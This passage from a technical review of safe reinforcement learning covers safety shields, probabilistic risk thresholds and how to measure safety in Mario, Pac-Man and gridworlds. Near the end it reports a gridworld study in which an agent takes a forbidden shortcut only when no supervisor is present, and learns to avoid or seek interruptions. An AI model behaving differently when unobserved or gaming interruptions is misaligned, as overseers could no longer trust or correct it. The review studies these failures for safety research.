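The combined agent learned faster than plain A3C against both this opponent and a skilled one that followed hand-written rules. Against the skilled opponent, it also learned a better policy. Using 75 simulations worked better than 150, probably because a faster search can provide more demonstrations in the same time. Increasing the number of processors controlled by the search from one to three helped, but six were no better than three.

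Kartal and colleagues conclude that their method led to fewer suicides in training, but they report rewards rather than suicide counts. A tie and a loss both earn −1 in Pommerman, so a higher average reward shows that the agent won more often but doesn't show that it killed itself less often. Each result comes from only three training runs.

### Looking ahead in a learned model

Goodall and Belardinelli replaced the emulator with a learned world model, a network that predicts what follows each action. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) summarise this line of work in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*. The program runs the agent's current policy forward in the model many times and estimates how often it leads to a violation. The shield intervenes if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Goodall and Belardinelli derived bounds on the probability of a violation for both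 learned and exact models. In five Atari games, their version performed better and had fewer violations.

Sampling takes far fewer simulated steps than trying every sequence. Simulating 100 futures of 30 steps each takes 3,000 steps, while a full search with 18 actions takes 18 + 324 + 5,832 = 6,174 steps to reach a depth of only 3. But sampling estimates how likely the agent is to get into trouble if it follows its own policy, whereas a full search determines whether the agent can still escape.

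A learned model can also be wrong, especially about events missing from its training data. If Mario never touches a turtle in that data, the model may predict that he can run through one unharmed. Unless someone has already recorded deaths from touching turtles, the agent must die that way itself before the shield can work.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that shields based on learned models generally have no guarantees when data are limited. Their method uses recorded transitions to calculate a range for each transition's probability, wide enough to contain the true value with high confidence. They design the shield for the worst case within these ranges. As more data arrive, the ranges narrow and the agent gets more freedom. In their experiments, shields built from single best estimates of the probabilities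 sometimes failed to keep the agent safe. However, the method needs a finite set of situations, so for a video game someone would first have to reduce the screen to a manageable number of them.

### Choosing the best safe action

A shield that only prevents violations can leave the agent stuck. If it replaces every unsafe move with "stop", an agent whose usual route is blocked will stand in front of the obstacle forever. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) suggests temporarily loosening the shield when the agent stops making progress. Jin and colleagues instead search for the best safe action.

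They start with Dyna-Q, an algorithm that learns a value for each action in each state, along with a model of the environment. It uses this model to practise on simulated steps between real ones. Their predictive shield works as follows:

1. It checks whether the agent's preferred actions are safe for the next N steps. If they are, the agent carries on.
2. If not, the program makes a temporary copy of the values for all nearby states.
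3. It simulates steps in this area, replacing unsafe actions just as the shield would, and updates the copied values.
4. The agent chooses an action using the updated values, and the shield checks it once more before executing it.

Jin and colleagues trained an agent in small grid worlds of 36 or 49 cells, then changed the grid. In the first test, new obstacles blocked the agent's usual route. In the second, a gate on the route stayed closed until the third step. The table gives the number of steps the agent took divided by the smallest number possible:

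| Method | Blocked route | Closed gate |
|---|---|---|
| Dyna-Q, retrained on the changed grid | 1.000 | 1.354 |
| Shield that replaces unsafe moves with "stop" | never arrived | 1.000 |
| Predictive shield, N = 0 | never arrived | 1.073 |
| Predictive shield, N = 1 | 1.062 | 1.058 |
| Predictive shield, N = 2 | 1.046 | 1.050 |

Looking one step ahead was enough to get the agent around the new obstacles without retraining. Looking two steps ahead shortened the route slightly but raised computing time from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds per step. The simple shield did best at the gate because waiting happened to be the right choice. Jin and colleagues note that if the gate stayed closed until the seventh step or later, the agent should take the detour instead.

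The method assumes the designer already has a controller that can keep the agent safe, so the search improves performance rather than finding dangers. It also has trouble with moving enemies. After three steps, an obstacle that moves at most one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells, more than half of either grid. A shield that had to avoid all of them would leave the agent little room to move.

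### What each method needs

The methods differ most in what the designer has to provide:

| Method | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computed shield (Alshiekh and colleagues) | a safety property and a hand-written model | a model of a whole game is hard to write |
| Bounded-prescience shield (Giacobbe and colleagues) | a safety property and an exact copy of the game that can save and restore its state | dangers beyond the horizon |
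| Tree search (Kartal and colleagues) | a simulator and the game's reward | a small sample can miss the only escape |
| Learned world model (Goodall and Belardinelli) | a safety property and data that include catastrophes | wrong predictions about unfamiliar events |
| Predictive shield (Jin and colleagues) | a model and a controller that is already safe | moving obstacles |

For a game that runs in an emulator, the bounded-prescience shield requires the least work from the designer. It can also prevent the agent's first death if the danger is within the search's range. But it has to stay in place after training and needs the emulator at every decision, so it can't protect a robot, or an agent in an online game whose server doesn't let players save and restore its state. A hand-written or learned model could still work in those settings, but the designer would have to deal with its errors.

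## Why chance in the game weakens fixed rules

A search in the emulator protects Mario only if the game then does what the simulation did. Similarly, an override that sends "jump" works only if Mario then jumps. In a game with chance, the same command can have different results, so a rule that always works in a deterministic game may work only most of the time.

### Where the randomness comes from

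The outcome of an action can be uncertain for several reasons, and a designer has to deal with each differently:

- The game may use random numbers, for instance to decide where an enemy appears. According to Giacobbe and colleagues, Atari games compute everything from a starting value called a seed, and some take the seed from the timing of the player's first actions. A search that saves and restores the whole emulator also restores these numbers, so its simulation includes the outcome.
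- An opponent may be unpredictable. If a person or a separate program controls it, the emulator can't simulate a choice that the opponent hasn't made yet.
- Researchers add randomness to tests so that an agent can't succeed by memorising one sequence of actions. They may start the game with up to 30 empty actions or a piece of recorded human play, repeat each action a random number of times, or use sticky actions, often with a 25 percent chance in every frame. Random starts are over before the agent takes control, but the other settings can disrupt an escape.
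- The actor draws its actions at random. A mask or an override deals with this, because it applies whatever the actor would have drawn.
- The screen doesn't show everything, such as whether the jump button is still down or what lies beyond the edge. These facts aren't random, but a rule that relies on the screen will find that the same picture sometimes leads to death and sometimes doesn't.

### Is Super Mario Bros random?

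The Mario theses describe their setting as stochastic, but the game itself is probably deterministic. An emulator that starts from the same memory and receives the same button presses on the same frames should produce the same game every time. Folkers's recorded button presses fit this, since they always led to an escape from 20 pixels away. A designer could check by replaying one recorded episode several times and comparing the frames.

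Afriyadi and Utomo's test episodes ended in different ways, even though their Double DQN agent had no actor to draw actions at random. This may be because the agent still took occasional random actions to explore.

If the game is deterministic and every episode starts from the same state, the randomness in the theses came from the agents' initial weights and the actions they sampled. An override that failed at a particular Goomba would then fail again whenever Mario approached it in exactly the same way, so the designer could find and correct the mistake. But the death counts would provide little evidence of how well these rules handle chance, because every action a rule commanded took effect.

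### When a command doesn't get through

Suppose the game uses sticky actions, so it has a 0.25 probability of repeating the previous action instead of following each new command. Mario is running towards a Goomba, and the override sends "jump". If the command fails, he keeps running and the override sends it again at the next decision.

Let m be the number of spare decisions, meaning the number of times the jump can fail before it is too late. Mario dies only if m + 1 commands in a row fail, which has a probability of 0.25^(m+1). The last column assumes that he meets 20 enemies in a game:

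| Spare decisions m | Risk per enemy | Risk of at least one death |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 99.7% |
| 1 | 6.25% | 72% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 27% |
| 3 | 0.39% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 0.5% |

Each spare decision divides the risk per enemy by four but adds 12 pixels to the trigger distance, assuming four frames per decision and the invented closing speed of 3 pixels per frame used earlier. Mario will then usually jump earlier than he needs to, and his landing spot will vary. The designer has to choose a distance at which both early and late jumps are safe.

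The example assumes one random draw per decision. If the game makes a new random draw every frame, a command held for four frames fails completely only 0.4 percent of the time (0.25⁴), although it may take effect a frame or two late.

Sticky actions most weaken rules that intervene only at the last moment. A bounded-prescience shield lets the agent continue as long as the simulation contains at least one safe sequence of actions. If the simulation leaves out sticky actions, the shield intervenes when m is 0, and Mario dies a quarter of the time. Giacobbe and colleagues tested their shield only with random starts, so its perfect record on shallow properties might not hold with sticky actions.

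Recorded sequences are also fragile. Releasing and re-pressing the jump button takes two commands, each with a 75 percent chance of getting through. Both get through only 56 percent of the time, so the jump fails 44 percent of the time. A sequence with four button changes runs on schedule only 32 percent of the time. A rule that checks whether Mario has left the ground, and tries again if he hasn't, is more reliable than replaying a recording.

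Small risks add up over many steps, even when there are no enemies. If an agent has a 0.001 chance of dying at each step, its chance of dying within 2,000 steps is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86 percent. To keep the risk over those 2,000 steps at 1 percent, the risk per step would have to be about one in 200,000.

### Rating actions by their risk

Chance also undermines the division into safe, critical and fatal states. Under Hans and colleagues' strict definition, a state is supercritical if survival isn't guaranteed. With sticky actions, every state in which Mario is running towards a Goomba could be supercritical.

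A probabilistic shield gives each action a number instead: the lowest probability of catastrophe that the agent can still achieve after taking it. A program computes this number from a model of the game by working backwards. Let v_k(s) be the lowest achievable probability of a catastrophe within k steps of state s. It is 1 if s is unsafe. In every other state, v₀(s) is 0 and

v_k(s) = min Σ P(s′|s,a) v_{k−1}(s′)

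where P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a leads to state s′, the sum covers all possible next states, and the minimum is over the actions. The sum for a single action is that action's risk.

The shield then compares the risks with a threshold. With an absolute threshold λ, it allows an action if

risk(a) ≤ λ

With a relative threshold δ between 0 and 1, it allows an action if

δ × risk(a) ≤ risk of the safest action

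At δ = 0.5, for example, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one.

In the Goomba example, jumping with m spare decisions has a risk of 0.25^(m+1). Running on uses up one spare decision, so its risk is 0.25^m. The two thresholds give different results:

| Spare decisions | Risk of running on | Risk of jumping | Absolute, λ = 0.01 | Relative, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10% | 0.02% | either | jump only |
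| 4 | 0.39% | 0.10% | either | jump only |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.39% | jump only | jump only |
| 0 | 100% | 25% | jump only | jump only |

The absolute threshold in effect computes a trigger distance, because it lets Mario run until he has three spare decisions left. The relative threshold makes him jump as soon as the Goomba comes within the shield's horizon, because continuing to run is always four times as risky as jumping, even when both risks are tiny. If the safest action has no risk, a relative threshold above zero blocks every action that carries any risk.

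A relative threshold is more useful when every action is risky. If the safest action has a risk of 30 percent and another has 40 percent, a relative threshold of δ = 0.5 allows both. An absolute threshold of 1 percent allows neither, so the designer has to add an exception. In the last row of the table, the jump's risk of 25 percent is far above the threshold, but the shield permits it because it is the safest action left.

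### Pac-Man and the limits of ten steps

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues tested a relative threshold on Pac-Man. They first observed the ghosts in small mazes and counted how often a ghost moved in each direction, depending on roughly where Pac-Man was. They used these counts to calculate the probabilities for the model.

The model of Pac-Man left out the dots because they don't affect safety. For one maze, this reduced the number of states from about 10^50 to about 10^12. A model checker, a program that computes exact probabilities for a given model, then rated Pac-Man's moves over a horizon of ten steps.

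The agent used Q-learning and had no actor. The points for dots, wins and losses were the same as in Noothigattu and colleagues' version, and the agent lost 1 point per step. The table shows averages over 300 training games, with the shield switched on throughout in the shielded runs:

| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
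| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

In the largest maze, the shield raised the score by almost 470 points without producing any wins. Each loss carries a 500-point penalty, so to average 340 points, the shielded agent must have eaten at least 84 dots per game at 10 points each. It survived much longer than the unshielded agent, but a ghost still eventually caught it.

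Jansen and colleagues explain that looking ten steps ahead isn't enough to keep three or four ghosts from surrounding Pac-Man. To save computing time, they also calculated the risk from each ghost separately and then combined the results, which may have contributed to the problem. If Pac-Man is in a corridor with a ghost at each end, he can escape the left ghost by going right and the right ghost by going left. Each calculation finds an escape, even though it leads toward the other ghost.

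A longer horizon would not necessarily solve the problem. Computing the shield for the largest maze already took about five and a half hours on one processor core. Errors in the ghost model also build up with every step. Over an unlimited horizon, the probability of being caught is often 1 whatever Pac-Man does, which makes the ratings useless.

### Computing the risk during play

Most of the states in such a model never occur in a given game. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) therefore computed the risks during play, using a two-player version of Snake. The agent has no decision to make while its snake travels along a corridor, so the program uses this time to calculate the risk of each option at the next junction, considering every route the other snake might take and how likely each one is. If the other snake commits to a route before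 then, the program can recalculate with less uncertainty.

The program may not finish before the agent reaches the junction, so the agent must be able to wait. Könighofer and colleagues add that the method probably won't work if the agent has to make a decision in every state. Mario has this problem because he must choose an action every few frames, although an emulator can pause the game during training.

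They also examined whether a deep Q-learning agent learns to be safe from training with a shield. Some shields only blocked risky actions, while others also gave the agent a negative reward for each blocked action. All the shielded agents performed better during training than an agent without a shield. But in most experiments, the policies they learned were less safe than the unshielded agent's, and the negative rewards did not change this.

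This is a warning about the penalties for blocked proposals discussed earlier. The worked example covered only one state, but a network has to generalize to new states. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that the shield should stay on after training.

### A slippery cliff and a patrolling adversary

Until recently, using a probabilistic shield with an ordinary learning program took a lot of manual work. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present a Python library that computes a shield and passes it to the agent as an action mask. They also supply small grid worlds with an automatic translation into the model checker's input language. They trained PPO agents, which have an actor and a critic, unlike the agents in the Pac-Man and Snake experiments.

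In the first grid, the agent has to cross slippery tiles beside lava. It has a 0.1 probability of slipping north or south, depending on how the tile tilts. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for slipping into the lava. Pranger and Könighofer trained the agent with a shield, five times with an absolute threshold of 0.01 and five times with 0.001. The threshold determined how far the agent had to stay from the lava. With either threshold, the agent earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell in. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

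The second grid contains an adversary that patrols a fixed route. Here, the threshold was zero, and the model allowed for any move by the adversary, including the worst one for the agent. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided the adversary. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid it, and its reward stayed low.

The shield in the second test was designed for an adversary far more dangerous than the real one. The agent still reached the goal, so the grid must have had enough room to avoid the adversary. In a narrow corridor, the same design could have blocked the only route. The library also has to list every state of its model individually, which currently limits it to small problems.

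### Why a limit on each action doesn't limit the whole game

An absolute threshold of 1 percent limits the risk of each action, so the agent can still die in more than 1 percent of games. In the Goomba example, the shield lets Mario run until he has three spare decisions left, which gives him a 0.39 percent risk of dying per enemy. Over 20 enemies, his risk of dying reaches 7.5 percent, even though no action exceeds the threshold.

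*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Markov decision processes), by Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), gives an example that doesn't depend on a limited horizon. A player faces three gambles in a row, each with a 10 percent chance of death. The player can skip the first two but has to take the third.

Suppose the designer wants a total risk of at most 20 percent. Taking the first gamble, skipping the second and taking the third gives a risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19 percent, so the shield allows the first gamble. If the player survives, taking the second and third gambles also gives a risk of 19 percent from that point on, so the shield allows the second gamble too. But taking all three gives a total risk of 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1 percent. Whether the second gamble is acceptable depends on whether the player took the first, so a shield that looks only at the current state can't make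 the right decision.

Keeping a record of past risks helps but doesn't completely solve the problem. Heck and colleagues prove this with a game that starts with a coin toss. Heads leads to one room and tails to another, and each room has a safe door and a fatal one. The permitted risk is 50 percent.

A player who would choose the fatal door only after heads has a risk of exactly 50 percent, so a shield that never interferes with an acceptable policy has to allow that choice. The same applies to a player who would choose the fatal door only after tails. But a shield that allows both choices also allows a player to choose the fatal door whichever way the coin lands, and that player is certain to die. When the coin lands on heads, the shield cannot observe what the player would have done after tails.

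The proof shows that for any permitted risk strictly between 0 and 1, there are games in which no shield can both guarantee that the risk stays within the limit and allow every acceptable policy unchanged. If the permitted risk is zero, a shield can do both.

Heck and colleagues then describe shields that give up part of one aim. Their "optimistic" shield starts with an allowance, the permitted risk minus the lowest achievable risk. It subtracts the extra risk of each choice, weighted by the probability of getting that far. In the three-gamble example, the allowance is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The first gamble uses 0.09 of it. The second would use another 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, so the shield blocks it. The optimistic shield works in this example, but in the coin-toss game it allows both fatal doors, because it treats each room as if the player would have chosen safely in the other.

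A "pessimistic" shield assumes the worst about everything it hasn't observed. It guarantees that the limit holds, but in the experiments it allowed the agent no more freedom than a shield that rules out all avoidable risk.

Their most successful design starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each episode, the program checks the risky actions the agent proposed, one by one, and adds each to the permitted list only if a player taking the most risk the new list allows would still stay within the limit. In the coin-toss game, it would permit whichever fatal door the agent proposed first and always block the other. The program has to wait until the episode ends because changing the list during play could break the guarantee.

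They tested these shields on small models, including a drone that makes deliveries and can collide with others. One agent ignored safety and had a 24 percent risk without a shield. In the table, the second shield allows an action if its risk is at most a fixed amount above that of the safest action. Each entry gives the resulting risk and the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed:

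| Permitted risk | No avoidable risk | Threshold on each action | List extended after each episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0%, 21% allowed | 0.1%, 21% allowed | 0.9%, 21% allowed |
| 5% | 0%, 21% allowed | 0.1%, 21% allowed | 4.9%, 25% allowed |
| 20% | 0%, 21% allowed | 24%, 100% allowed | 16%, 54% allowed |

The threshold on each action was too strict in the first two rows, and in the third it blocked nothing and exceeded the limit. The extended list stayed within the limit every time. However, the method requires complete knowledge of the model, and the largest model tested had about 87,000 states.

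### When nobody knows the probabilities

A shield's calculations are only as accurate as the probabilities in its model, which designers usually have to estimate from recorded play. If Mario has jumped over a Goomba 100 times without dying, the obvious estimate of the risk is zero, but the true risk could still be a few percent.

The worst-case method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, introduced in the previous section, replaces each estimate with a range. For an event that never occurred in N attempts, the upper end of the range is

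1 − (τ/2)^(1/N)

where τ is the accepted chance that the range misses the true value. At τ = 0.05, 100 safe jumps give an upper limit of 3.6 percent, and 10,000 give 0.04 percent. If 1,000 ranges all have to be right at once with 95 percent confidence, each needs a much smaller τ, and the limit after 100 safe jumps rises to about 10 percent.

The method also limits the risk over the whole game. The agent starts with a risk budget, and with every action it must set a budget for each possible next state. A catastrophe counts as a budget of 1. The average of the next states' budgets, weighted by the worst probabilities in the probability ranges, must not exceed the current budget.

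In the three-gamble example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.2. If it takes the first gamble, the budget b left if it survives must satisfy 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × b ≤ 0.2, so b is at most 0.11. Taking both remaining gambles would require 0.19, so the shield blocks the second. The agent can still skip it, because the final gamble alone requires only 0.1.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, within the model, their shield rules out every unsafe policy and no safe one. This is consistent with the theorem of Heck and colleagues because the shield in that theorem's proof receives less information. In the coin-toss game, an agent with a budget of 0.5 has to tell Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' shield before the toss whether it wants to spend the budget on heads or on tails.

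They tested the method with PPO on three environments, one of them Pac-Man, using 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Shields built from single estimates failed with small to moderate samples, often while the agents earned high rewards. The robust shields stayed within the limit but at first reduced the reward. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, the smallest samples left the ranges so wide that the program couldn't build a shield. Each safety measurement comes from only 15 test episodes, averaged over three runs, so the proof is better evidence for the guarantee than the measurements are.

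Uncertainty can also come from the detector. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) describes shields that take noisy sensor readings and adjust the actor's action probabilities instead of sorting actions into safe and unsafe. The shields work with actor-critic methods such as A2C and PPO.

A simple version would multiply each action's probability by its chance of being safe, then rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose the actor gives "right" a probability of 0.6, "jump" 0.3 and "wait" 0.1, and the output of an unreliable detector implies that their chances of being safe are 0.3, 0.95 and 0.3. The new probabilities are 0.36, 0.58 and 0.06. This makes dangerous actions less likely, but the agent still runs right about a third of the time, which is far too often if the Goomba is really there.

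### Forbidding every risk or accepting some

A worst-case rule guards against every possible outcome, however unlikely. With sticky actions, such a rule can forbid all progress, because the game could in theory repeat "right" any number of times. Once Mario starts running, he might run into the first Goomba whatever the agent does, so a shield that allows no risk would have to keep him at the start of the level. Random frame skips are easier to handle because they have a maximum length, so the designer can assume the longest one every time.

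A probabilistic rule lets the agent play but allows some deaths. Even a 1 percent risk per game means about 100 deaths over 10,000 training games. That may be a large improvement for an agent that would otherwise die thousands of times, but it isn't acceptable if the outcome must never happen.

Worst-case rules therefore suit dangers that the agent can avoid without giving up much, such as an adversary in an open grid. Where every route involves some danger, the designer has to decide how much risk is acceptable and should set that limit for the whole game rather than for each action.

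Heck and colleagues show how much a ban on avoidable risk can restrict an agent. In a slippery corridor with a pit, an agent that ignored safety fell into the pit 12.5 percent of the time. A shield that tolerated no avoidable risk prevented every fall but allowed only 2 percent of the agent's choices. The list extended after each episode allowed 20 percent when the permitted risk was 10 percent, but no more than the strict shield when the permitted risk was 5 percent.

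## Measuring whether the agent became safer

After deciding how much risk to accept, a designer has to check whether the agent stays within that limit. A drop in deaths, the most obvious measure, isn't enough to show this, because an agent can avoid dying by standing still. The other common measures can also improve for reasons unrelated to avoiding danger.

### What each measure hides

| Measure | What it records | How it can mislead |
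|---|---|---|
| Deaths per episode | deaths divided by episodes | falls if the agent stops before it reaches danger |
| Cumulative deaths | all deaths since training began | mixes early mistakes with present behaviour |
| Violations per frame | unsafe events divided by frames played | falls if the agent waits, because waiting adds frames |
| Survival rate | share of episodes without a death | treats running out of time as a success |
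| Episode length | steps until the episode ends | is highest for an agent that stands still |
| Score | points or reward | can rise while the agent keeps breaking the rule |
| Interventions | how often a rule blocked or replaced an action | falls if the detector misses threats |
| Worst-case risk | the average over the worst episodes, starts or levels | depends on few examples, so it is uncertain |

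An agent can greatly lower its violations per frame by waiting. If Mario runs off and dies after 200 decisions, he has 0.005 deaths per decision. If he first stands still for 1,800 decisions and then dies the same way, the rate is 0.0005, ten times lower, even though he still dies once.

On a graph of cumulative deaths, the slope shows the current death rate and the height shows how many times the agent has died so far in training. If the line is high but flat, the agent died often while learning and now rarely dies. The measure can't distinguish between agents that die in every episode, because their totals equal the number of episodes even if one agent gets twice as far as another. This is probably why four of Folkers's five Mario configurations had identical totals.

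Abdul Aziz treats longer episodes as generally better because the agent can keep playing for longer. This is reasonable in a game that lasts until the player dies, but a good Mario player reaches the end of the level quickly.

An agent can meet a limit on average cost and still have rare, severe failures. Suppose the limit is 5 per episode. Over 100 episodes, one agent has a cost of 5 every time, while another has no cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 50 in the other ten. Both average 5 and meet the limit, but the average over the worst tenth of episodes is 5 for the first agent and 50 for the second.

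### The agent that is safe because it stops

In all three Mario theses, the death count doesn't show whether an agent got past a threat or never reached it. Folkers's agent with the fewest deaths ran against a pipe until time expired, Milenov didn't count timeouts as deaths, and Abdul Aziz's agent with the override probably spent its later episodes letting the time run out.

A designer can avoid much of this by recording how every episode ended: at the flag, in a death or on the clock. It also helps to divide deaths by progress. In this invented example, each agent plays 100 episodes:

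| Agent | Deaths | Average distance per episode | Deaths per 1,000 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 2,000 pixels | 0.30 |
| B | 10 | 300 pixels | 0.33 |

B has a sixth of A's deaths, but it is slightly more likely to die over the same distance.

This measure is still imperfect, because an agent that covers only the easy start of a level will have a low rate. It is more informative to count how many times Mario reached each obstacle and how many times he died there. If he dies in 50 of 1,000 arrivals at the first Goomba and 60 of 200 arrivals at the first pit, the risks are 5 and 30 percent. If an agent never reaches the pit, its risk there is left blank rather than recorded as zero.

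A map can reveal a stuck agent even faster. Tomilin and colleagues recorded where their Doom agents went during the most recent 1,000 episodes and plotted this as a heatmap of the level. An agent stuck at a pipe would show up as a single bright spot.

Another solution is to build progress into the safety measure. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives each of its small test environments a performance function, a score that the agent never sees. The score measures what the designers want, including both the task and safety. In most of the tasks with a goal, the agent gets 50 points for reaching it and loses 1 point for each step, up to 100 steps.

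In one of these environments, a box blocks the way, and the agent loses 10 points of performance if it pushes the box into a corner, where it stays stuck. An agent that does this and reaches the goal in ten steps scores 50 − 10 − 10 = 30, losing 10 points for the steps and 10 for the box. An agent that never moves scores −100. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that it may seem odd for a harmless agent to score below an unsafe one, but they want the performance function to represent everything the designer cares about.

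A single score depends on how the designer weighs safety against the task. If the penalty for ruining the box were 200 points instead of 10, doing nothing would score higher than reaching the goal unsafely. Reporting violations and progress separately lets readers apply their own weights.

### Setting up a fair comparison

To measure a constraint's effect, a designer has to compare agents that differ only in that constraint. Abdul Aziz doesn't make clear whether the agents with and without the override both trained with the extra penalty for deaths. If only one did, the penalty could explain part of the difference between them.

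When the constraint being tested is a reward penalty, the agents with and without it have to train on different rewards. The designer can still score both with the game's original reward, as Tomilin and colleagues did for their fixed-penalty agent.

The comparison also needs simple baselines:

- **An agent that acts at random.** Folkers's random agent did unexpectedly well, so a trained agent in that setting must beat it before its training counts as a success.
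- **A random agent with the rule switched on.** If a trained agent with the same rule does no better, the learning has added nothing.
- **An agent that never moves.** Its death count shows how much safety is available for free.

Researchers then remove each part of the constraint in turn, called an ablation. Milenov tested the distance signal only with three critics, never with one, so nobody can tell whether the signal alone would have reduced deaths.

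Another useful test would replace the distance with a random number of similar size. If the agent still got stuck and rarely died, the cause would be the disturbance to the network, not the information about Goombas. A backup policy could be tested in a similar way, by having the program switch to it at random moments, as often as the real detector does.

While looking for the cause of the policy collapse, Folkers froze the network's shared layers at their random starting values. The agent could still get past obstacles such as pipes, so success at the first few obstacles is weak evidence that an agent has learned to recognise what is on the screen.

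The designer should also test the agent in conditions it hasn't trained on. Leike and colleagues train an agent in a world with a bridge over lava, then move the bridge one cell up or down. An agent that has only memorised its route walks into the lava. An agent can pass by watching where the lava is, or by learning a route that keeps well away from it.

In Mario, the equivalent tests use new levels and sticky actions. A new level tests the detector as well as the agent. If the designer repeats the test with correct enemy positions from the game's memory, detector errors cannot have caused any deaths that remain.

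### Switching the rule off

When a rule stays on during testing, the death count measures the agent and the rule together. Testing every agent both with and without the rule separates them. The numbers below are invented and give deaths in 100 episodes:

| Agent | Rule on | Rule off |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 20 | 90 |
| Trained without the rule | 12 | 35 |
| Trained with the rule | 10 | 80 |

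The agent trained with the rule is the safest while the rule is on. When the rule is turned off, that agent dies almost as often as one that acts at random, so it has learned little about danger. If the designer plans to remove the rule, the agent trained without it is the better choice.

When the designer tests the agent without the rule, learning has to be off, or the agent will start learning from the deaths that the rule used to prevent. The designer can also leave the rule on and count how often the agent proposes a forbidden action, as Saunders and colleagues did in Pong. This is useful where a real accident would do a lot of damage, but it covers only the situations the agent reaches while the rule is on.

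Leike and colleagues built an environment in which the agent can take a shortcut across a marked tile. It loses 30 points for doing so, but only if a supervisor is present, which happens in half of all episodes. The agent can see whether the supervisor is there, so it earns the most reward by taking the shortcut only when the supervisor is absent. The performance function deducts the 30 points in both cases. A safety test should likewise count every forbidden action, whether or not a rule or penalty was active.

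The number of interventions needs the same care. Leike and colleagues note that an agent may learn to avoid or seek interruptions if they affect its reward, and that policy-gradient methods, the family that includes actor-critic agents, are vulnerable to this unless modified. Suppose a program subtracts a penalty whenever it blocks Mario from running at a Goomba. The agent can avoid the penalty by jumping in time or by approaching in a way that the detector misses. The number of interventions falls in both cases. To tell them apart, the designer needs a separate count of the threats Mario meets, taken from the game's memory instead of the detector.

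In an emulator, the designer can also check whether each intervention was necessary. The program saves the game, lets the agent's own action through, and continues with the rule off to see whether Mario dies. If he survives most of the time, the rule intervenes more often than necessary.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent completes 300 test episodes without a catastrophe. If the true probability of a catastrophe is p per episode, the chance of n clean episodes in a row is

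(1 − p)ⁿ

The largest p that remains plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one for which this chance is 5 percent. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the "rule of three", after 300 episodes without a death, the risk could still be as high as 1 percent per episode, or about 100 deaths in 10,000 games. Showing that the risk is below one in 10,000 requires 30,000 episodes without a death, which would take about two days at the speed of Folkers's training runs.

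If the agent dies once in the test, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, and two deaths raise it to 6.3/n. One death in 300 episodes is therefore compatible with a risk of up to 1.6 percent. (The previous section's formula for unseen events gives a slightly higher limit, about 3.7/n, because it splits the 5 percent error between both ends of a range.)

The rule of three depends on several conditions that are easy to violate in a video game:

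- **The episodes must be independent.** If the game has no randomness and the agent always takes its most probable action, 300 episodes from the same start are 300 copies of one episode. Random starts help only if there are enough of them. Giacobbe and colleagues avoided the issue in their Atari audit by testing every start that their setup allowed.
- **The agent must stay the same.** A clean stretch during training gives no such guarantee, because the next update may change the policy.
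- **The test must resemble later use.** A clean record on Mario's first level puts no limit on the risk in the second, or in a version with sticky actions.
- **The designer must fix the number of episodes in advance.** An agent with a true risk of 1 percent has about a 5 percent chance of surviving 300 episodes. If the designer tries ten equally risky agents and reports whichever has a clean record, the chance that at least one qualifies is about 40 percent.

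The limit also applies per episode, not per danger the agent faces. An agent stuck at a pipe can easily complete 300 episodes without a safety violation, but those episodes show only that standing at a pipe is safe.

### How many training runs

Playing more episodes with one trained agent gives a better estimate of that agent's risk, but it doesn't show whether the same method would produce another safe agent. Folkers's runs showed that identical settings can produce very different policies, so the designer has to train several agents from different random seeds to judge a method.

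If the results vary between runs with a standard deviation of s, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the average extends this far on either side:

| Runs | Distance from the average |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 s |
| 5 | 1.2 s |
| 10 | 0.7 s |
| 20 | 0.5 s |

One run gives no estimate of the standard deviation s, so no margin of error can be calculated for the differences between single curves in the Mario theses. Pranger and Könighofer shade one standard deviation around each average in their graphs. With five runs, the confidence interval is slightly wider than the shaded area.

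Detecting a smaller difference between two methods takes more runs. If the methods differ by twice the standard deviation between runs, about six runs of each give an 80 percent chance of detecting it. If they differ by one standard deviation, the same chance requires about 17 runs of each. These figures assume that results follow a bell curve, which is doubtful when most agents learn well and a few collapse completely.

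For safety, the collapsed runs may matter more than the average. If all five agents trained with a method turn out safe, up to 45 percent of future agents could still be unsafe, by the same reasoning as in the rule of three. With 20 safe agents out of 20, up to 14 percent could still be unsafe. Both figures come from the exact formula because the shortcut 3/n is too rough for such small samples.

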